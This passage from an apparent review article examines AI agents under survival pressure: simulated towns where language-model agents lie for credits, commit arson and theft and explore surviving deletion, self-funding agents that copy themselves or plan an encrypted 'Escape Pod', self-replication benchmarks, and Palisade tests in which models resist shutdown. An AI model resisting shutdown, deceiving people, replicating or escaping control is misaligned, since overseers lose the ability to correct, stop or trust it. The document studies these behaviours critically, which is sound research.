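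Separating a learned tendency from a learned role is harder, because both come from the same text. Researchers could follow Tice and colleagues by training models with and without stories about machines that fight to survive, then test them all in the grid world. Each model in that study took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, or around $60,000 at $3 an hour. Those models were small, and models of that size might not play the game well enough to test. Stories about people trying to stay alive would be much harder to remove, since they appear in news, history, medicine and most novels.

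## Emergence World: five simulated towns with an energy budget

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns in parallel for up to 15 days. The researchers work at Emergence AI, a company that builds AI agents for businesses. Each town had ten language-model agents, the same rules and the same map of over 40 locations, including a library, a police station and a town hall. The agents had more than 120 tools, whereas Masumori and Ikegami's agents chose among six actions on an almost empty grid. Four towns each used a different model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used all four. As in Masumori and Ikegami's study, nobody trained the models further.

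Each agent has a role, such as explorer or conflict mediator, and keeps a log of events, a diary and notes on its relationships for the whole run. Many tools work only in certain places, so an agent has to go to the town hall to vote. If seven of the ten agents support a proposal, a language model acting as an invisible administrator carries it out. A vote can change the constitution, create a new agent or delete an existing one.

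### How an agent stays alive

An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. To recharge, it has to go home and spend compute credits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits. Every few days the agents present evidence of what they have achieved and vote on who deserves new credits. An agent can also receive credits from a neighbour or steal them. A theft takes all the victim's credits, up to ten. The only other way an agent can die is by losing a vote on its deletion.

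Agents in the grid world could find food on the ground, but here an agent depends on its neighbours for almost all its credits beyond the first three, so one that works hard without impressing them may run out. Akkil and colleagues do not say how fast energy falls or what a recharge costs, so it is hard to judge how difficult survival was.

### Survivors, crimes and votes

A crime in this study is a punch, theft or arson that succeeded.

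| Town | Survivors out of 10 | Crimes | Voting | Articles added to the constitution | Time until all agents died |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 | – |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour | 12 | – |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | A few proposals | 0 | About 4 days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | Proposals but no votes | 0 | Within 7 days |
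| Mixed | 3 | 352 or 237 | Most votes of all, about 55% in favour | 15 | – |

The crime totals come from Emergence AI's announcement, *Emergence World*, and news reports repeated them, including *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026). The paper also reports zero crimes for Claude and the same number of survivors, but it shows the other towns' totals only as curves on a chart. For the mixed town, the announcement gives 352 crimes and the paper gives 237, with no explanation for the difference. The paper attributes 28 fires to one agent, Flora, in one part of the text and 56 in another. ThePrint reports 204 crimes for Grok instead of 183. The totals are best treated as approximate.

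The crime totals are also misleading as a comparison between Gemini and Grok. Gemini's 683 crimes over 15 days and Grok's 183 over four days both average about 46 a day. The dates in the paper's logs suggest that both towns ran slightly longer, which would lower both averages, Grok's more. The paper reports that crimes made up 5.3% of all actions in the Gemini town and 4.6% in the Grok town. Gemini's total is larger mainly because its agents survived longer and kept committing crimes. However, Grok's agents were dying during those few days, so the rate per living agent may have been higher than the daily average suggests.

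The same problem affects the figures for lying. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to flag possible deception and then checked the flagged messages against the town's records. In the Claude town, they confirmed 18 messages in which an agent begged for credits while it still had some, typically claiming to have none. This was the highest total of any town, and the Grok town had only four. But the Claude total covers 15 days and the Grok total covers four, so both towns averaged roughly one a day. A lie sent to five neighbours also counts as five messages.

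The voting rules may explain part of Claude's 98% approval rate, which the company describes as rubber-stamping. The proposer counts as a supporter, so a proposal passes as soon as six other agents vote for it. Claude's proposals received an average of 5.7 votes, which suggests that voting often stopped once a proposal passed. Up to three opponents could have gone unrecorded each time.

### Running out of energy and harming others

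The four single-model towns show that managing energy and refraining from harm are separate abilities. Claude's agents did both, and Grok's did neither. Gemini's agents stayed alive but burned buildings and punched each other. GPT-5-mini's agents harmed almost nobody but died because, according to Emergence AI, they failed to take the actions survival required.

Grok's agents did not die from punches, which can't kill in this world. Crime could have contributed to their deaths indirectly, because a theft takes credits that the victim needs and a fire closes a building for four hours. But Gemini's agents committed crimes at a similar rate and all survived. Akkil and colleagues do not list the cause of each death.

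One of their examples suggests that poor energy management played a part. A Grok agent called Mira told its neighbours that it had no energy left and was dying, and asked for one credit, although it had about 15 credits that it never used to recharge. Akkil and colleagues classify this as deception. If Mira's energy really was that low, it looks more like Mira didn't understand how to stay alive.

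Most of the crime didn't help the agents survive either, because only theft brings in credits. The headline of Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* suggests otherwise. According to Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*, Gemini's 683 crimes included 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts, so at most 65, under 10%, could have been thefts. The paper counts 237 crimes in the mixed town, of which 24 were thefts.

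The prompts are a better explanation for much of the violence. Agents had to maintain their "influence" as well as their energy. The prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to raise influence, though it also stated that violence was criminal. The conflict mediator's role description called for physical confrontations, and the intelligence specialist's role description encouraged that agent to take what it could. The first recorded fight in the Grok town was between these two agents. The arson tool's description reserved it for characters driven to "destruction, revenge, or chaos", which seems to invite agents to play such characters.

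Akkil and colleagues included these tools to create moral dilemmas. Claude's agents had the same prompts and tools but committed no crimes, so the models responded differently to the opportunity. This difference provides little evidence about whether a model would harm others because its own survival was at stake.

### Do agents behave like their neighbours?

Akkil and colleagues looked in the mixed town for *normative drift*, their term for a change in an agent's behavior caused by the norms of the agents around it. The table compares each model's behavior in the mixed town with its behavior in its own town.

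| Model | Agents in mixed town | Crimes in mixed town | Crimes per 100 actions, mixed town | Crimes per 100 actions, own town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 219 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 | 10 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 3 | 0.04 | 0 |

Only one of the Claude agents, the risk researcher Kade, turned to intimidation and theft. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each. (The count of three includes the threat, although threats are not among the crimes defined above.) Emergence AI concludes from its Claude agents' intimidation and theft that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. Kade's behavior looks more like retaliation, and nobody in the Claude town gave Kade a reason to retaliate.

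Kade also had more opportunities to commit crimes in the mixed town, where it took 4,122 actions, compared with 1,826 in the Claude town. At its mixed-town rate, Kade would have committed 1.3 crimes on average in the Claude town, with about a one-in-four chance of committing none.

Grok's agents changed far more, and Akkil and colleagues attribute the improvement to the peaceful majority around them. But in the mixed town, Grok played only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. Gemini played the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, who had both been in the opening fights in the Grok town. A fairer comparison would use only the same three roles from the Grok town, which the published logs would allow. Grok's violence also tended to come in chains of revenge, and these could have ended early because fewer neighbours hit back, without any change in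 norms.

In the mixed town, Gemini agents committed crimes about a hundred times as often as Claude agents, although they all had the same neighbours. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes.

Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but a simpler explanation is that seven agents had died, as the company's announcement reports. Mira cast the deciding vote for its own deletion, which it described in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". According to Verdict, Mira also voted to remove its partner after both had turned to arson. If the town lost its two main offenders, crime would have fallen even if the survivors had developed no restraint.

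To test for drift, researchers could place one Claude agent among nine Gemini agents and another, in the same role, among nine Claude agents, and repeat both arrangements several times. They would also need to separate retaliation, such as stealing only from a neighbour who burned the agent's house, from unprovoked crime, such as starting to rob strangers. An agent that commits unprovoked crime may have adopted a norm rather than reacted to its circumstances.

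### One reported run per town

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and say the general outcome was consistent, but they report only one representative run for each and do not say how much the numbers varied between runs. The ten agents in a town influence one another, so they can't be treated as ten independent trials.

The models were not equally matched. Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper versions because of the workload, and they warn that the results are not a ranking of companies. The names Fast, Flash and mini indicate lighter models, while Claude Sonnet is larger than Anthropic's Haiku. The Grok version also answers without reasoning first, which could have hurt its planning.

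Agents could read live news and search the internet. The towns received the same weather and news, so the live feeds probably don't explain the large differences between them. But nobody can repeat the experiment under the same conditions unless they turn the feeds off, which the platform allows. Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the number of agents, the mix of roles or the length of the run, and that counting votes and crimes is an imperfect way to measure governance and safety.

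The company has a commercial interest in its conclusions. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, told Verdict that no amount of safety training inside the models would keep such systems predictable. He called for a separate safety layer based on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish what a system can do. None of the five towns had such a layer, so the experiment can't show whether it would help. Some of the harm could have been prevented without one, since agents without an arson tool could not have burned down buildings.

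Outside commentary has added little scrutiny. Gizmodo's *Researchers put AI models in charge of a simulated society* said that the experiment did not seem to define a crime, but the paper does define one. Gizmodo also took the 98% figure to mean that nearly all of Claude's proposals passed, but the figure refers to individual votes.

In September 2026 the company announced a follow-up with seven towns and staged crises, such as phishing attacks and misinformation. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. When they believed that people might shut the experiment down, they explored ways to survive deletion. Barkley attributes these findings to the company and does not say how often each happened.

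### TerraLingua's controlled variations

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, has a simpler world but a stronger design. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid with 50 units of energy each. They use energy at every step, find food, and can give energy to neighbours or take it from them. An agent dies when its energy runs out or after at most 100 steps, so the population can last only if agents reproduce. Agents can also leave notes on the grid for others to read and edit.

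All agents use the same open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The researchers compared eight versions of the world and ran each five times, for up to 3,000 steps. The table shows six of the versions.

| Version | Difference from the core version | Average life of the population (steps) | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | – | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Unreadable notes | Agents can write notes but not read them | 2,251 | 3.3 |
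| No motivation | The prompt gives only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Long memory | Agents see the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
| Abundance | Plentiful food, and the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 |
| Creative | The prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.6 |

In the remaining versions, the researchers removed the agents' personality traits or deducted ten units of energy per note. The deduction led to early extinction.

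The creative agents died out with little conflict, and as in the GPT-5-mini town, violence was not the cause. They wrote the most notes, gathered little food and hardly reproduced, so the population disappeared after about one lifetime. Encouraging them to be creative was enough to cause this, with no change in the food supply.

Populations with plentiful food lasted 419 steps on average, compared with 755 in the long-memory version, where food was scarce. The long-memory version is the fairest comparison because agents in both versions saw 20 steps of history. Communities with plentiful food also showed the most aggression and fighting over territory of any version. By contrast, the two-agent starvation trials placed agents in extreme scarcity.

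TerraLingua concludes that moderate scarcity encourages cooperation. But agents with plenty of food may have fought more because they met more often. The reported rates are per agent or per community and don't adjust for the number of meetings. The behaviour was also labelled by a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and with only five runs per version, the differences could be due to chance.

Cooperation did not reliably extend survival. When agents couldn't read notes, they helped each other less and showed the highest rate of aggression per agent, yet their populations lasted longest. The team suggests this is because these agents had less information to process at each step. This explanation would also fit the poor results with longer memory. If so, survival may depend as much on how well a model handles its prompt as on how it treats other agents.

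### What long runs cost

Neither study gives a total cost. The five reported runs of Emergence World contained 70,489 actions. Companies charge for model use by the token, or word fragment. If each action required one model call with a 20,000-token prompt, at $3 per million tokens, the prompts would cost six cents per action and about $4,200 for all five towns. The models' output would add to the bill, while reusing stored parts of the prompt or choosing cheaper models would lower it.

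Ten runs of each town would cost about $42,000 on the same assumptions. The towns run in real time, so ten 15-day runs would take five months one after another, though researchers could run them side by side. TerraLingua used an open model that anyone can run on their own hardware, and completed 40 runs. If the population stayed at 20, an average run of its core version would require about 33,000 decisions, nearly half as many as all five reported Emergence towns combined.

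## Agents that must pay for their own computing

Researchers set the price of staying alive in Emergence World, but an agent that rents a server has to pay whatever the provider charges, in real money. Two projects from 2026 put language-model agents in roughly this position. Automaton is free software that anyone can run, and its developers make large claims about it. In OpenLife, Masumori and colleagues kept six agents running on the internet for about twelve weeks and published the results.

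### How an Automaton lives and dies

Conway Research's *Automaton* (2026) starts by creating a cryptocurrency wallet. Whoever holds the wallet's secret key controls the money, so the agent needs no bank account or proof of identity. The agent then repeatedly reads its balance and history, decides what to do, uses a tool and observes the result. It can rent its server and buy model calls through Conway Cloud, which accepts *stablecoins*, digital tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar. According to TBPN Digest's (2026) summary of an interview with the developer Sigil Wen, the agent is meant to earn enough to pay for its own existence.

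A background program monitors the balance even while the agent sleeps, and the agent's behaviour depends on which of four stages it is in:

1. *Normal*: it uses a leading model and wakes often.
2. *Low compute*: it switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops inessential tasks.
3. *Critical*: it keeps model use to a minimum and seeks "any path to revenue".
4. *Dead*: the balance is zero and the agent stops.

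An agent with money to spare can copy itself. It rents another server, puts money in a new wallet and writes the copy's first instructions. The copy must then pay for its own computing. The agent can also edit its own code while running, though the software logs every change, limits how often the agent can make changes and protects certain files.

One protected file contains three rules, which every child inherits. The agent must never harm anyone, must earn its living through honest work, and must never deceive, though it owes strangers no explanation of its strategy. The first rule overrides survival, so the agent should die rather than break it. In Toda's terms, the rules make survival a means. The instruction to seek any path to revenue, which applies when the agent is closest to death, instead favors treating survival as an end.

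### What Conway Research has shown

Conway Research calls Automaton the first AI that can earn its own existence. The public code implements the wallet, the stages and the copying, but the project's description reports no earnings and no test of whether agents obey the rules. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* points out that the main components already existed and that Conway's contribution was to combine them under the constraint that the agent must earn or die. It adds that nobody has yet verified whether Conway Cloud works at any meaningful scale.

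The closest thing to a field report is *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a blog post by Tiphis written in the voice of an Automaton called Fortune Cat. According to the post, the agent had $7.61 in credit after more than 230 hours. It had created 371 child agents, which it describes as short-lived workers, and all of them were dead. The post lists "revenue models that actually work" without giving the income from any of them, and ends by asking for tips. Nobody has confirmed the account, and a person could have written it.

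### Six agents on the open internet

OpenLife provides much better evidence. Masumori and colleagues assigned their agents no job and gave them an initial balance of $600, apparently each. Two agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on the open model Gemma 4. None earned enough to keep going before the money ran out, so from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day, regardless of earnings. This relaxed the survival pressure just as it was about to have its full effect, because agents were supposed to die when their budgets ran out.

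They blame the failure partly on the agents, which were not yet good at sustained work they chose themselves, and partly on an internet built for people. Phone checks and CAPTCHAs keep agents from opening accounts. The first agent, sami, describes its attempts in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* (samiopenlife). Two publishing sites blocked its accounts, a third limited how often it could post, one job market rejected all its bids, and another never led to any work.

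The agents adapted their strategy. At first they posted in bulk, which drew little response and at least one complaint of "slop". Later they wrote pieces that only they could write, chose platforms that suited them better and built relationships with particular contacts. They also became more suspicious after one agent, liv, accepted a software access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. The agents then began recording how much they trusted each contact. On about day 79, sami published a book of its essays, and on day 85 a stranger bought it for $5.

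The researchers did much of the supporting work, creating accounts, repairing failures and adding tools, often at an agent's request. A seventh agent changed code and settings under human supervision.

The researchers also changed what the agents read about themselves. OpenLife runs on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform whose default prompt described a personal assistant with no independent goals. The prompt prohibited self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition and power-seeking, and encouraged the agent to stay silent unless addressed. In late April, the researchers removed these instructions and told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". They changed "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other" in the transcripts that agents reread.

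Spontaneous messages rose steeply afterwards. However, the researchers counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written to the agent in the previous 15 minutes, so ending the habit of silence would have raised the count by itself. They acknowledge that they can't separate the agents' own tendencies from the effect of the new prompt. The extra activity also didn't make the agents self-supporting.

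### The cost of waking up

A language model runs only when software calls it, so an agent meant to act on its own needs regular calls. Early in the deployment, OpenLife called its agent every five minutes, or 288 times a day. At an assumed three cents per call, this would cost $8.64 a day before the agent did any useful work. An agent that did nothing else would use up $600 in 69 days. On the later allowance of $15 a day, it would have $6.36 a day left for work.

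The agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep until the researchers lengthened the interval between wake-ups. Waking once an hour would cost 72 cents a day, but a customer might then wait an hour for a reply. Later, the agents could set the interval themselves.

Retrieving memories also costs money. In a small test on sami's memory, giving the model an index of everything stored there took about 20,000 tokens per question, while searching a network of linked facts took 721. At $3 per million tokens, a question costs about six cents with the index and a fifth of a cent with the network. The cost of using the index grows as the agent accumulates memories.

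Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, state the condition for an agent to pay its own way:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The left side is the agent's expected revenue over some period. The right side is the total cost of model calls, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts over the same period.

Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee survival, because income is irregular while bills are steady. Suppose an agent spends $15 a day and gets a $100 job at random times, once every five days on average. Its profit averages $5 a day, but if it starts with $100, it still has about a 55% chance of running out of money at some point. Starting with $600 reduces the risk to under 3%. An agent with a sound business can therefore run out of money because its starting balance was too small, so its failure would be poor evidence of incompetence.

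### Has any agent covered its costs?

The accounts of sami's finances differ. The blog post reports a budget of $30 a day and $50 from one early job, building a bot for a client. Masumori and colleagues report $15 a day and call the $5 book sale the first income that an agent earned outside a task they had assigned. The $50 job would be consistent with this if the researchers had assigned it, but neither account mentions that they did. The researchers' figures are more trustworthy. The blog's spending total is exactly 79 times $30, so it was probably calculated from the daily budget rather than taken from bills. The post also advertises essays from "a year" of self-examination, although the agent was only 79 days old.

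build or die's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026) provides figures from a similar commercial platform. Its agents sell small data services, such as current cryptocurrency prices. When a program requests the data without paying, the server replies with a price, and the program pays and asks again. The platform says that many agents earn money, but its busiest listed service had received 32 calls at one cent each, while the agent behind it had spent $6.96.

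The page gives no revenue totals, but its deposit figures allow an estimate. The eight agents' deposits are all $15 or slightly more, and for two of them the amount above $15 equals one cent for each of their listed calls. If the amount above $15 is revenue for every agent, the eight earned $1.02 in total.

| Agent | Period | Spending | Income | Share of costs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sami, from the researchers' figures | 85 days | At most about $1,200 | $5 | At least 0.4% |
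| sami, from its blog | 79 days | $2,370 | $50 | 2% |
| Eight build or die agents | 37 days | $51.73 | About $1 (estimate) | 2% |
| Fortune Cat | 230+ hours | Not reported | Not reported | Unknown |

None of these agents is known to have covered its costs. The figures also leave out human labour. Ten minutes of help a day at $30 an hour would add $5 to the daily bill, as much as sami's book sale brought in.

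Other agents have earned more. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's claim that an agent made about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, or about ten cents a post. They also mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, which became a millionaire on paper. That money came from "meme coins", tokens whose price depends on attention, so it doesn't show that an agent can cover its costs by working.

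In tests on paid freelance tasks, agents can sometimes produce enough value to cover their running costs. But in these tests the agent is given one task at a time and doesn't have to find customers. Masumori and colleagues found that their models were competent at solving assigned problems but much weaker at finding problems whose solution would keep them running.

### Learning without retraining

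OpenLife's agents adapt by editing the text their model will read next time. One process pairs each recent action with its outcome, and the language model then judges these pairs in words, without giving a score. Another process adds recurring lessons to a file on how to act, which the agent can follow or ignore. Separate files hold the agent's description of itself. An Automaton also keeps a description of itself, and it can additionally rewrite its code or switch to a different model.

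In both cases the model's weights stay the same. Deleting sami's files would leave the same Claude Sonnet 4.6 that everyone else uses, with nothing retained from sami's 85 days of looking for income.

Developers could train on such a deployment by fine-tuning a model on records of its profitable periods, much as Dodgson and colleagues did with attempts that gained storage. This would be straightforward with an open model such as Gemma 4, but there are far too few successes to learn from. OpenLife's six agents made only one small sale in about 70,000 model turns, and it is hard to tell which of sami's earlier decisions led to it. Developers would probably need simulated customers to get enough examples, and a model trained on those might learn tactics that work only in the simulation.

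Copying can change a population of agents without retraining, because survival filters their text and code. If profitable Automatons write instructions for their children and unprofitable ones die, the instructions that survive will be those that led to income.

The operators of build or die claim that the threat of death makes their agents finish work faster, but they publish no comparison with otherwise identical agents that get a refill when their balance runs out.

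### Income from fraud and spam

Qu and colleagues warn that an agent that keeps adjusting its behaviour to earn more may drift into spam, phishing or other illegal work, even if its developer never intended it. Automation makes some frauds profitable at very low success rates. If writing and sending an email costs a tenth of a cent, a scam that takes $50 from one recipient in 50,000 breaks even.

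Automaton's written rules forbid this, but COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* argues that writing a rule down doesn't make an agent follow it. Words such as "harm" and "genuine value" require judgement, and an agent about to run out of money has a reason to interpret them in its own favour. The software that protects the rules is also part of a system that the agent can mostly rewrite. Because an agent switches to a cheaper model as its money runs low, the model with the most reason to break the rules may also be the worst at applying them. COAI Research concedes that current versions probably can't cause serious harm.

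Selection could spread dishonesty even if no agent decided to become dishonest. Suppose a group of nine honest agents doubles in number every 20 days, while one dishonest agent earns more and its line doubles every 10. After 60 days there are 72 honest agents and 64 dishonest ones, and after 100 days there are 288 honest agents and 1,024 dishonest ones.

Masumori and colleagues respond to such concerns by arguing that their agents depend on budgets, platforms, human help and recognition from other agents, and could lose this support if they behave badly. The researchers monitor the agents, can halt any of them, and are cautious about releasing the full code. They report no harmful escalation, seizure of resources or attempt to escape containment so far, but say this does not guarantee safety. Their argument is reasonable for agents that depend on people who are watching them, but less convincing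 for an agent that harms strangers and whose suppliers don't check what it does.

Capable models can harm strangers even when they don't need money. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cyber test in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, objects to self-funding agents because they lengthen the feedback loop between people and AI. Bankless contrasts this objection with a defence by the developer Nader Dabit, who argues that people in crypto have often made progress by releasing strange experiments before anyone understood their value. The two views are compatible if the experiments are small and someone can stop them.

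### Copies that an owner can't recall

An owner can stop a single agent by switching off its server, but this becomes harder once the agent has copies elsewhere, each with its own money. Qu and colleagues say that a family of agents can persist when it creates working copies faster than others shut them down.

Unless the agents steal computing, this rate depends on their profits. If an agent makes $1 a day and a new copy costs $20 to set up, it can afford one every 20 days. If providers shut down each copy after 15 days on average, an agent makes an average of 0.75 copies before it is shut down, and the family dies out. At $2 a day, it makes 1.5 copies and the family grows. An agent that loses money, as those in the table apparently did, can copy itself only until its starting funds run out.

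Automatons that run on Conway Cloud are also vulnerable for now, because one company could switch them all off. OpenLife's agents have designed an "Escape Pod" that allows an encrypted copy of an agent to move elsewhere if the group agrees that the agent's host machine has failed. The researchers present this as mutual aid, but people would need to keep control over what counts as a failure, since a deliberate shutdown could look much like a crash.

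AISI's *RepliBench* tests the skills an AI model needs to copy itself. Its 86 tasks cover obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, copying onto new computers and staying there. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a subset of the tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still considered models unlikely to copy themselves successfully in the real world.

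AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that models were best at the early stages of self-replication, obtaining money and computing, and struggled to copy themselves and keep their access. OpenLife's agents had great difficulty getting money, probably because they dealt with real sites that could ban them and real customers who could ignore them, while AISI simulated payment services and cloud providers where it could. AISI also tests the steps separately, so a model that passed every test might still be unable to replicate, though failure is evidence that it can't.

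These results are more than a year old, and newer models do better on related tests. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reported in May 2026 on Palisade Research's tests of whether agents could break into computers and start working copies of themselves there. The success rate had risen from 6% to 81% in a year. The researchers had chosen weakly defended machines and told the agents which ones to attack. An agent that could do this on the open internet wouldn't need to earn anything, because its victims would pay for the computing.

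### Who is liable?

Courts don't treat software as a legal person, so they consider whether the people who developed, deployed or operated it are liable. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a judge allowed product liability claims against a chatbot's developers to proceed after a teenager's suicide. Responsibility is harder to trace when an agent funds itself, because its developer may have lost interest and the agent that caused the harm may be a copy of a copy with rewritten code. COAI Research points out that an Automaton's creator is allowed to inspect everything the agent does but has no duty to step in.

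One proposal is to give such agents a limited legal personality, like a company's, so that courts could fine them or require them to carry insurance. Qu and colleagues warn that people might then launch agents to do things they don't want to answer for themselves. They prefer to make the agent's money seizable and to keep anyone who materially helps to deploy it or profits from it liable. They expect early developers to take a share of their agents' income, which would leave a trail to someone who can be sued.

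Seizing the money is also difficult, because moving funds from a cryptocurrency wallet requires its key. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, which would at least stop an agent from paying for its server. Compensating victims is harder. If Fortune Cat harmed anyone, its $7.61 would cover little of the damage. A compulsory deposit or insurance policy would have to be in place before the agent started.

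Qu and colleagues also recommend monitoring for unusual automated purchases of computing and making it harder for machines to pass as people, which CAPTCHAs and identity checks already do to some extent. Masumori and colleagues say these barriers are among the main reasons their agents can't support themselves, and would like the internet to accommodate agents. Removing the barriers would help honest agents earn money, but it would also remove one of the few current limits on dishonest agents.

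## Shutdown and agents that value staying on

The simplest way to stop an agent is to switch it off, but this works only if the agent doesn't interfere. A survival reward gives an agent a direct reason to interfere, because it earns no reward while it is off. An agent without a survival reward may still have an indirect reason, because it can't finish its work while it is off.

### What an off switch costs an agent

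Suppose an agent earns one point per step with a discount factor of 0.99, and its operator plans to switch it off after ten steps. Those ten steps are worth 9.6 points, while running forever is worth 100. The agent would therefore give up as much as 90.4 points to prevent the shutdown. Even an attempt with a one-in-twenty chance of success is worth up to 4.5 points.

The table repeats this calculation for agents with other rewards.

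| What earns reward | Total if the operator switches it off after step 10 | Total if it runs forever | Most it would give up to stay on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per step | 9.6 | 100 | 90.4 |
| Ten points for a single task, finished at step 8 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 0 |
| Ten points for a single task, finished at step 20 | 0 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten points per task, with a task finished every ten steps | 9.1 | 95.5 | 86.4 |
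| Minus one point per step | −9.6 | −100 | Nothing, since it gains by being off |

An agent with an endless supply of tasks has almost as much reason to stay on as one rewarded for surviving. But an operator can remove the first agent's reason by cancelling its tasks, while the agent rewarded for surviving keeps its reason even when it has no work.

The sign of the reward also affects whether an agent seeks shutdown. According to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), an optimal agent will shut itself down if its reward is zero at shutdown and negative everywhere else, much like the agents that did better by dying. A bonus for each step survived or a penalty for death corrects this, but it also gives the agent a reason to avoid the off switch, unless the software treats shutdown differently from death.

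A designer could instead try to compensate the agent for being shut down. If the agent expects 100 points from continuing to run, a reward of 100 points at shutdown makes it indifferent. However, the reward has to match what the agent expects at that moment. A starving agent expects much less than 100 points from the rest of its life, so the same reward would give it an incentive to get itself switched off.

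These sums describe incentives, but an agent may not act on an incentive it hasn't discovered. XLand's agents fell into chasms because nothing in their training had trapped them. Similarly, a foraging agent that has starved thousands of times but never encountered an off switch may treat the switch like any other object. An agent that can work out that it earns nothing while off can discover the incentive without that experience. So a survival reward probably becomes more dangerous as the agent better understands its situation.

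### The instrumental argument

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to become more efficient, protect its goal from change, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Chin explains that nobody has to program these drives in. A chess program whose only goal is to win has a reason to avoid being turned off during a game. Survival is a means to the program's goal, as it is for Toda's fungus-eater, so that reason should disappear when the game ends.

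Alexander Turner and colleagues turned this argument into theorems in 2021. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), they represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself, so an agent that enters it can never reach any other state. A robot might, for instance, be able to settle in the left room, settle in the right room or switch off. If someone assigns three different rewards to these outcomes at random, being off gets the highest reward a third of the time. With 99 rooms, that falls to one time in 100. Under most assignments of rewards, the best policy avoids shutdown.

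The theorems apply to an agent that acts optimally in a world with a finite number of states. The shutdown results also assume that the agent maximizes its average reward over the long run. "Most" here means most ways of shuffling rewards among states. Designers don't choose rewards this way, so the results may not hold for most of the rewards they choose.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the argument to agents that learn their goals. They assume that training determines the agent's goal only in situations it has met, and that every goal consistent with training is equally likely. They put the agent in a new situation from which it can't return to any familiar one. For each goal that favours shutdown, they construct another by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting.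 If there are many such states, goals that favour shutdown are a small minority. The argument also requires non-negative rewards and a discount factor close to one.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. He argues that trained models generalise much as people do. Someone who has learned not to steal, for example, will probably leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one. He also points out that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want. For such an agent, a request to stop is evidence that continuing would do harm. Thorstad disputes the claim that agents would resist shutdown even when their actions were leading to a catastrophe, but he accepts that some models resist in some situations.

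His objections are less reassuring about agents trained to survive. A designer who rewards an agent for every step it survives has deliberately made being off one of the worst outcomes, so the argument no longer depends on what holds for most reward functions. His point about several goals still applies, since the agent could also learn to respect requests to stop, but that goal would have to outweigh survival.

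### Palisade's tests

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* describes software tests that Palisade Research ran on thirteen language models before its robot-dog test. Each model solved a series of maths problems and ran a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would trigger a script that shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it answered further problems anyway. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports more than 100,000 trials in total.

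The results depended heavily on the instructions. According to Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when nobody had told them to allow it. Telling them to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task only lowered its rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when Grok 4 was told to prioritize shutdown over everything else.

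Other accounts give different figures. Chin reports that in early trials o3 resisted in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction and 7 of 100 with one, while Claude and Gemini models almost always complied. He puts Grok 4's resistance rate at about 90% even under the strengthened instruction, and *Existential Indifference* gives a top resistance rate of 97% under explicit instructions not to interfere. The placement of the instruction may explain part of the difference. Thorstad's figures are for instructions in the user's message, and Palisade found that models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, which sets up a model before the user writes anything.

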